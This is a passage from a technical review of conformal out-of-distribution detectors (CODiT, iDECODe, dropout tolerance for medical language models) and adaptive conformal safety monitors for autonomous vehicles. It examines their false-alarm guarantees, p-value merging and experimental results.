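Suppose that in 8% of normal windows the car is waiting at a red light and nothing in view moves. Like a stuck camera's footage, such a window looks the same after every change, so the network can only guess which change was applied. If it gives each change equal probability and does better on all other normal windows, each p-value for a red-light window will be about 0.08 with a large calibration set. This is correctly above 0.05, since such windows make up 8% of normal driving. But five such p-values combine to F = 0.005, so CODiT would flag every red-light window, and its false alarm rate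 would be at least 8% whether the nominal rate was 5% or 1%.

The false alarm rate can also be calculated for an extreme case of dependence between the p-values. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Trade-off between validity and efficiency of merging p-values under arbitrary dependence*, treat Fisher's method as a threshold on the geometric mean of the p-values. For a 5% test of independent p-values, their formula puts the threshold at 0.160 for n = 5 and 0.248 for n = 20. Suppose that the score depends only on the window, whatever the change, and that the calibration sets are large. This is a constructed case that nobody has measured. The n p-values would then be nearly identical, and their geometric mean would be roughly their shared value. It would fall below the threshold, causing a false alarm, about 16% of the time at n = 5 and 25% at n = 20. With the gait study's n = 100, the rate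 would be 31%.

Real scores depend on the change drawn, so the true false-alarm rate should be lower. But there are only five changes, so 20 draws must repeat some of them. Except for shuffling, repeating a change produces the same clip and so much the same score. In a milder constructed case, where each change comes up four times and the five resulting p-values are independent, a nominal 5% test still has a false-alarm rate of about 18%.

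iDECODe avoids all this, because dependence among scores does no harm if they are summed before the ranking.

However, the authors also checked the false alarm rate on normal driving videos. They used 34 of 48 drives for calibration and the other 14 for testing, and repeated this with five random splits. At n = 5, the average false alarm rate stayed close to ε for thresholds from 5% to 50%, so the dependence in these data was probably far from the extreme case. In a similar check on CARLA drives, the average was again close to ε.

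However, the check used all the overlapping windows from the calibration drives, about 862, whereas the theorem requires one window per drive. It also used n = 5, while the CARLA comparison used 20 and the gait study 100, and dependence causes larger errors at larger n. When the authors did take one window from each of 14 drives, false alarms stayed well below ε, which they attributed to the small calibration set. Coarse p-values do make Fisher's method more cautious, but this can hide an error that raises the false alarm rate.

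Kaur and colleagues note that their bound would extend to a stream of windows if each window had its own independent calibration set, but that is too slow in practice. With a fixed set, they expect the average rate on a sequence to match ε or be "even higher".

Even if the false alarm rate were exactly 5%, testing ten windows a second would produce about 30 false alarms a minute. These would often come in bursts, because overlapping windows share most of their frames. An operator would rather have one decision for a longer stretch of driving.

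### Merging the results of a whole drive

Kaur, Yahan Yang, Sokolsky and Lee extended CODiT to drives of any length in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Dependent Data for Cyber-physical Systems with Conformal Guarantees* (2024). Jha is not an author of this paper. The extended detector computes F for each window as the window slides along the drive, then combines these values with a merging function. The group's later detector for language models also uses a merging function.

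Neighboring windows are plainly dependent, so Fisher's method would be a poor choice for this second step. The 2024 paper instead compares four functions, for which Vovk and Wang (2020), in *Combining p-values via averaging*, give constants that make the result valid under any dependence whatsoever. For K p-values, one can take:

- K times the smallest (the Bonferroni method)
- twice the arithmetic mean
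- e ≈ 2.72 times the geometric mean
- e ln K times the harmonic mean, if K is greater than 2

The harmonic mean's constant is cautious for small K, and Vovk and Wang also derive the exact value. It is about 2.75 for K = 3, where e ln K gives 2.99, and about 4.56 for K = 10, where e ln K gives 6.26. (Their table lists these constants divided by ln K, although its heading suggests otherwise.)

Which function works best depends on how the strangeness is spread over the drive. Here are two made-up drives with ten windows each:

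| Merging function | Constant for K = 10 | One window at 0.001, nine at 0.5 | All ten windows at 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest p-value | 10 | 0.010 | 0.20 |
| Harmonic mean | 4.56 | 0.045 | 0.091 |
| Geometric mean | 2.72 | 0.73 | 0.054 |
| Arithmetic mean | 2 | 0.90 | 0.040 |

At ε = 0.05, the Bonferroni method and the harmonic mean detect a brief skid that the other two methods miss because they average it with the rest of the drive. Only the arithmetic mean detects the drive that is slightly odd throughout. The length of the drive also matters, because Bonferroni multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of windows, which is 600 for a minute of driving at ten windows a second.

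These constants work only if the inputs are valid p-values, so merging over windows does not correct for the dependence inside each window. Vovk and Wang require "bona fide p-values", which fall below any level x with probability at most x. In the extreme case above, F doesn't meet this condition, and the violation is worse at the low levels that matter for merging. With ten windows and ε = 0.05, the Bonferroni method flags the drive if any F is below 0.005. At n = 20, F would fall below 0.005 in about 19% of normal windows instead of 0.5%.

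Members of the group knew that Fisher's method needs independent p-values. In a May 2024 paper, Yang and colleagues, including Kaur and Lee, state this requirement and explain that they use the harmonic mean because data points in a window depend on one another. Their detector gives each frame a p-value based on its distance from the most similar stored training image, then combines the p-values in each window. On heavy rain, it flagged all 74 OOD drives and none of the 26 normal ones.

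CODiT claims that the harmonic mean keeps its guarantee even when the p-values are dependent, but that claim is too strong for the threshold it uses. Chen and colleagues classify that version of the method as valid only for some kinds of dependence, and only approximately, as ε becomes small. To cover every kind of dependence, the threshold for ten p-values would have to be about 4.6 times lower than for independent ones.

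Using one of the four merging functions inside each window as well could repair CODiT, since Vovk and Wang show that p-values can be merged in several layers. But none of the four returns a value below the smallest p-value it receives, so with 13 calibration drives the repaired detector would never raise an alarm at ε = 0.05.

Summing the n scores before ranking, as iDECODe does, is less wasteful. It takes at least 20 calibration drives before a single window can trigger an alarm at ε = 0.05. Merging a drive's windows afterwards takes at least 40 drives with the arithmetic mean, or 200 with the Bonferroni method and ten windows. Another option is to average the network's error over a whole drive and rank the average against those of other drives of similar length. This also takes 20 calibration drives and is valid however the windows depend on each other, but it gives a verdict only after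 the drive ends.

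## Language models, and monitoring safety directly

iDECODe and CODiT alter the input and measure how badly the model copes. Gupta, Kaur and colleagues (2025), in *Polysemantic Dropout*, whose last author is Jha, leave the input alone and disable parts of the model instead. They treat a question to a language model as unfamiliar if the answer changes easily, and they keep ICAD's ranking against a calibration set. In the same year Jha and Kaur also co-wrote a paper that doubts the purpose of OOD detection itself and proposes predicting safety violations directly.

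### Dropout tolerance

The detector is for language models fine-tuned for one field, which can fail badly outside it. When asked about other fields, MentaLLaMA, a model for analyzing mental health, connects most questions with mental health, and EYE-LLaMA, a model for ophthalmology, mostly makes things up.

Gupta and colleagues define a layer's dropout tolerance as the smallest fraction of its neurons that, when switched off, changes the model's answer. The non-conformity score is one minus this fraction. A network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so a single neuron responds to several unrelated concepts (polysemanticity) and a single concept involves many neurons. If a few of a concept's neurons are switched off, the rest can still represent it. Gupta and colleagues hypothesize that a specialized model has more of this redundancy for questions in its own field, so they expect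 familiar questions to have a higher tolerance. They don't measure redundancy separately, so the detector's performance is the only support for the hypothesis.

1. Let the model answer normally, and list the 30 neurons in layer 7 that are most active at the last token (word or word fragment) of the answer.
2. Switch off five of them and generate the answer again.
3. Ask GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, whether the new answer means the same as the original. (The paper's appendix names the smaller GPT-4o-mini.)
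4. If it does, switch off five more and try again, until the meaning changes or all 30 neurons are off.
5. Rank the score against those of the calibration questions to get a p-value for the layer.
6. Repeat for layers 15 and 22, from the middle and later stages of processing, and merge the three p-values. The main results use twice the arithmetic mean.

This takes a lot of computation, since a single question can require 18 extra answers and 18 judgments. The most robust answers take the most because the procedure runs to the end for them.

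### Tests on two medical models

Both models derive from Llama 2, a general model from 2023. The OOD questions came from COVID-QA, which covers scientific articles about COVID-19, and MedMCQA, which contains multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The authors removed MedMCQA's ophthalmology questions when testing EYE-LLaMA.

| AUROC (%) | EYE-LLaMA, COVID-QA | EYE-LLaMA, MedMCQA | MentaLLaMA, COVID-QA | MentaLLaMA, MedMCQA |
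|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw score, layer 7 | 53 | 54 | 73 | 72 |
| Raw score, layer 15 | 48 | 58 | 71 | 69 |
| Raw score, layer 22 | 48 | 57 | 70 | 70 |
| One p-value, layer 7 | 77 | 83 | 93 | 94 |
| One p-value, layer 15 | 61 | 79 | 78 | 78 |
| One p-value, layer 22 | 56 | 68 | 74 | 73 |
| Majority vote of the layers | 75 | 81 | 55 | 55 |
| Merged p-values | 83 | 91 | 95 | 96 |

Merging gave the best result in all four tests. The paper reports gains of 2% to 37% (in AUROC points), but in its table the majority vote trails merging by as much as 41 points. All the alternatives in the table are variants of the same method. A simple topic classifier might also separate questions about COVID-19 from posts about mental health, with far less computation.

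The 37-point gain of the merged detector over the raw layer-7 score, for EYE-LLaMA on MedMCQA, is also hard to interpret. Most of it appears when the raw score is converted to a p-value, a step that should have little effect, as was the case for iDECODe. The two rows must differ in some other way, perhaps in how they treat questions whose answer never changes, but the paper does not explain the difference.

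Question format may explain part of the high score on MedMCQA, which consists entirely of multiple-choice questions. Among the questions whose EYE-LLaMA answers changed most easily, 41% were multiple-choice, compared with 10% of those whose answers changed only after more than 30 neurons were turned off. Format can't explain all of the success, since MentaLLaMA did about as well on COVID-QA, which has no multiple-choice questions. Using each model's own data as OOD data for the other gave an AUROC of 93 for MentaLLaMA and 82 for EYE-LLaMA.

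### False alarms and coarse scores

For EYE-LLaMA, the measured false alarm rate stayed below ε at every threshold up to 50%, but for MentaLLaMA it exceeded ε in some cases at the higher thresholds. Gupta and colleagues attribute this to calibration data that represent the training distribution poorly. That explanation is doubtful because they randomly split one pool of familiar questions into calibration and test sets, which makes the two sets exchangeable however poorly the pool represents the training data. Chance variation over five splits could explain the higher rates instead.

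Another problem is how the detector treats answers that never change. In the EYE-LLaMA calibration data, switching off 30 neurons changed 91% of answers at layer 7, 74% at layer 15 and 56% at layer 22. The detector leaves out any layer where the answer did not change and averages the p-values from the rest, which can break the bound. Suppose a different 2.5% of familiar questions have a p-value of 0.025 or less at each of the three layers, and the other two layers drop out each time. Doubling the one remaining p-value gives at most 0.05, so a nominal 5% test flags 7.5% of familiar questions. A simple fix is to give an unchanged answer the lowest possible score, which makes its p-value 1, and always merge the p-values from all three layers.

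Gupta and colleagues multiply the harmonic mean by ln K, which Vovk and Wang give only as a limit for very many p-values. For three layers, this factor is 1.10 instead of the valid 2.75, so the false alarm rate of a nominal 5% test could reach 12.5%. This doesn't affect the main results, which use the arithmetic mean with its valid constant, and AUROC doesn't depend on the constant.

The coarseness of the scores is a more serious problem for practical use. Switching off neurons in steps of five, up to 30, allows only six scores per layer, and ties raise the p-value, making an alarm less likely. If a third of the calibration answers changed at the first step in every layer, no layer's p-value could fall below about 0.33, and twice the mean of the p-values could not fall below 0.67. The detector would then never raise an alarm at ε = 0.05, however good its AUROC. The true share is unknown,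 but in one test at layer 15, 59% of answers changed by the time ten neurons were switched off. Smaller steps would help but would require even more queries.

In 2026, Jha and Kaur's work on language models has moved toward judging answers. In *Cross-Modal Grounding for Calibrated Confidence in Vision Language Models*, Padhi, Kaur and colleagues (2026) note that a model can give the same wrong answer every time, so consistency is a poor guide to confidence. They use a second model to check the answer against the image, then adjust the confidence to match. This reduced their measure of calibration error by between 32.5% and 96.7%, but the method is not a conformal OOD detector. Other researchers still study unfamiliar inputs to language models. In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and Laidlaw (2026) attribute many safety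 failures to unusual prompts or responses that developers did not foresee.

### Unfamiliar inputs that do no harm

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) argue in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* that an OOD input to a physical system need not lead to a safety violation. Their coauthors include Jha, Kaur, Roy, Sokolsky and Lee, so the criticism comes from people who helped build iDECODe and CODiT.

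Their evidence is a standard control problem in which a cart moves left and right to balance a pole. They trained a small neural network to control it, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. The system counts as safe if, for 20 time steps, the pole stays within 12 degrees of vertical and the cart within 2.4 units of the center. The margin by which this rule holds is

ρ = the smallest value of 12 − |angle| and 2.4 − |position| over the 20 steps

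A positive ρ means the system satisfies the rule. If the pole never leans more than 5 degrees and the cart never strays more than 1 unit, ρ is 1.4.

For many settings, the movements became very unlike those in training while ρ stayed high. The controller handled different pole masses on average but did worse with stronger gravity and certain pole lengths. This one case is enough to refute the assumption that unfamiliar inputs always do harm, but a simulation with four state variables can't show how often they are harmless on a road.

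Lin and Lee (2025), in *Monitor and Recover*, also object on practical grounds to detectors that make a system abstain, citing iDECODe as an example. They argue that these detectors raise needless alarms, and that abstaining is a poor response when no human is there to take over. Needless alarms from medical monitors have led staff to ignore alarms, endangering patients. Lin and Lee prefer to monitor safety directly and, where possible, transform unfamiliar data until it resembles the training data. In image tests, such transformations partly restored a classifier's accuracy.

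### Predicting the violation

The safety monitor of Lin and colleagues works as follows in the driving experiments:

1. A neural network takes the vehicle's last five states (position, speed and heading) and predicts the next five.
2. The monitor computes the predicted safety margin, which is the smallest predicted distance to any obstacle minus the distance the vehicle must keep.
3. It raises an alarm if this margin is smaller than an allowance C for prediction error.
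4. Five steps later, when the true margin is known, it records how far the prediction was too optimistic.
5. It sets C so that a fraction of about 1 − δₜ of the recorded errors are no larger.

Ordinary conformal prediction would keep δₜ fixed, which works only if new errors are exchangeable with old ones. Adaptive conformal prediction, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021, corrects it after every step:

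δₜ₊₁ = δₜ + γ(δ − eₜ)

Here δ is the target miss rate, γ sets how fast δₜ adjusts, and eₜ is 1 for a miss, meaning the error exceeded the allowance, and 0 otherwise. Lin and colleagues use δ = 0.1 and γ = 0.005. Each miss lowers δₜ by 0.0045, which widens the allowance, and each success raises it by 0.0005. Nine successes offset one miss, so the miss rate tends toward 10% whatever the data look like.

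A wide allowance causes needless alarms, so the monitor also saves the situations it predicted badly. The authors retrain a copy of the predictor on these situations and add it to a set of predictors, and the monitor chooses from this set based on the current situation.

They tested the monitor in two simulations. In one, a small F1Tenth race car drove around four hallways using 21 lidar rays (laser distance measurements), and in the OOD conditions some rays were missing or noise was added. In the other, a car trained with one other vehicle on the track met up to five. Recall is the share of violations the monitor predicted, and precision is the share of its alarms that were correct.

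| Method | Recall / precision, 5 rays missing | Recall / precision, strongest noise | Recall / precision, 5 other cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction with no allowance | 0.48 / 1.00 | 0.79 / 0.97 | 0.82 / 0.71 |
| Ordinary conformal | 0.56 / 0.85 | 0.90 / 0.79 | 0.90 / 0.67 |
| Adaptive conformal | 0.56 / 0.92 | 0.96 / 0.61 | 0.97 / 0.54 |
| Adaptive, with retraining | 0.94 / 0.76 | 0.98 / 0.79 | 0.98 / 0.59 |

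With five rays missing, adaptive conformal prediction alone caught no more violations than ordinary conformal prediction. Retraining raised recall from 0.56 to 0.94 but lowered precision from 0.92 to 0.76. In the other two conditions, retraining improved both. Lin and colleagues attribute the drop in precision to the smaller number of large errors when rays were missing. The predictor had less to learn from and stayed less accurate, so the allowance had to remain wide.

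The high recall after retraining depends on the predictor having already learned from drives under the same fault, including crashes. In the hallway experiments, retraining took 2,000 to 4,000 passes through the saved data. A car that loses five lidar rays for the first time would have only the unretrained monitor. The method also doesn't eliminate needless alarms, since about four in ten alarms were wrong with five other cars on the track. The experiments don't include an OOD detector, so they don't measure how many alarms direct monitoring avoids.

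Lin continued this line of work in a doctoral thesis at the University of Pennsylvania, with Lee as adviser. The university's electrical and systems engineering department reported the defense on April 14, 2026. Kaur was an external member of the thesis committee.

### An average over time

Ordinary conformal prediction visibly failed in these simulations. Its allowance should have covered 90% of errors, but covered 72% under the strongest noise and 64% with five other cars. The adaptive bound needs no assumption about the data. Adding up the updates over T steps shows that the share of misses equals δ + (δ₁ − δₜ)/(Tγ), where δₜ is now the value after the last update. This value cannot fall below −γ, because a negative value makes the allowance infinite and rules out another miss. Starting from δ₁ = δ, the allowance therefore covers at least this share of errors:

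1 − δ − (δ + γ)/(Tγ)

For 200 steps, the longest hallway run, this is 1 − 0.1 − 0.105 = 79.5%, below the 90% target. It is below zero for runs of 23 steps or fewer, and comes within one percentage point of the target only at 2,100 steps or more.

The bound also applies only to an average, so a monitor that is right on every straight could meet it despite being wrong at every corner, where collisions are likely. The paper's safety theorem covers runs in which no alarm sounds, and guarantees that the safety rule holds in at least 79.5% of 200 steps on average. A run that ends in a crash without any alarm can still satisfy this, because the rule fails only in the last few steps.

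The algorithm doesn't quite match the theorem either. The theorem compares each prediction's error with the allowance at the time of the prediction. The algorithm measures the error five steps later and compares it with the newer allowance. If errors jump as the car enters a corner, the allowance may widen too late to cover a prediction, yet the algorithm may not record a miss. Storing the old allowance would fix this, though the delay would make the bound slightly looser. In the simulations, the measured coverage stayed within the stated limits.

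The most important assumption in practice is that the monitor has error-free information about the map, the vehicle's state and the obstacles. In the hallway tests, the faulty lidar affected the controller but not the monitor. A car that relies on cameras has no such separate source of accurate information. If its vision system fails to detect a pedestrian in fog, the pedestrian is missing from both the predicted distance and the "true" distance that the monitor later checks, so the error appears small and the allowance doesn't widen. A detector that flags the foggy image could still give a warning, so OOD detection is useful even if safety is the real concern.

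The two approaches can also be combined. A method by Mao, Wu, Wagner and Ruchkin uses several anomaly scores to estimate how likely a vision-based system is to stay safe. Safe Autonomous Systems (2026), the University of Florida research group that announced the method, says it also works on previously unseen kinds of anomaly.

### The "wrong questions" objection

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) accept the goal of OOD detection but argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that a classifier trained only on familiar classes can't achieve it. Some detectors check whether an input's internal features are far from those of the training data, and others check whether the classifier is unsure of the label. Neither is the same as checking whether the input came from a different distribution.

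A network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks was then shown dogs. It had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so their features overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%, barely better than chance. Scores based on the classifier's output, such as its confidence, also fail. At a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, they accept more than 60% of OOD images on average across 14 models. Some familiar images also look suspicious because they show several objects, which makes them ambiguous.

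Larger models reduce the problem only slowly. Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on both familiar and OOD features to estimate the best result that any feature-based detector could achieve. Even with the features of a very large vision model, the classifier fell more than five points short of a perfect AUROC on a hard dataset. They call this error irreducible, but that is too strong, because a nonlinear classifier might separate features that a linear one can't. Their results on feature selection are harder to dispute. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance by more than ten points on average, but the useful features differed from one OOD dataset to another.

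Much of this applies to equivariance scores. The version of iDECODe that compares class probabilities before and after a rotation can miss the same inputs the classifier gets wrong. If the network confidently calls a dog a cat both times, the score is near zero. The version that predicts the transformation doesn't need class labels, so that argument doesn't apply to it, but it measures whether the network can tell how the image was transformed. That can be easy for an unfamiliar truck on a road and hard for a familiar ball, because only the truck has an obvious right way up. The transformations that worked best for iDECODe also varied with the OOD data, much like the best features in Li and colleagues' tests. Dropout tolerance has a similar weakness if it reacts to the multiple-choice format rather than to unfamiliar topics.

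Li and colleagues also see a conflict between detecting a change in the data and staying accurate despite it. Engineers want a model to give the right answer on a noisy image or one from a different hospital, but such a model's outputs show less sign that anything has changed. In equivariance-based detection, for example, a network that is perfectly equivariant by design would give every input a score of zero.

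The best reply is that familiar data alone can't answer the question that Li and colleagues consider right. Their own use of Bayes' rule shows that the probability that an input is OOD depends on how likely that input is under the other distribution, which nobody knows in advance. Every detector therefore has to rely on some assumption about the inputs it should catch, and choosing transformations is one way to make one. The clearest success of this approach is CODiT's handling of a stuck camera, whose footage is bound to score badly on average. There is no comparable argument for dropout tolerance or for most of the images on which iDECODe was weak.
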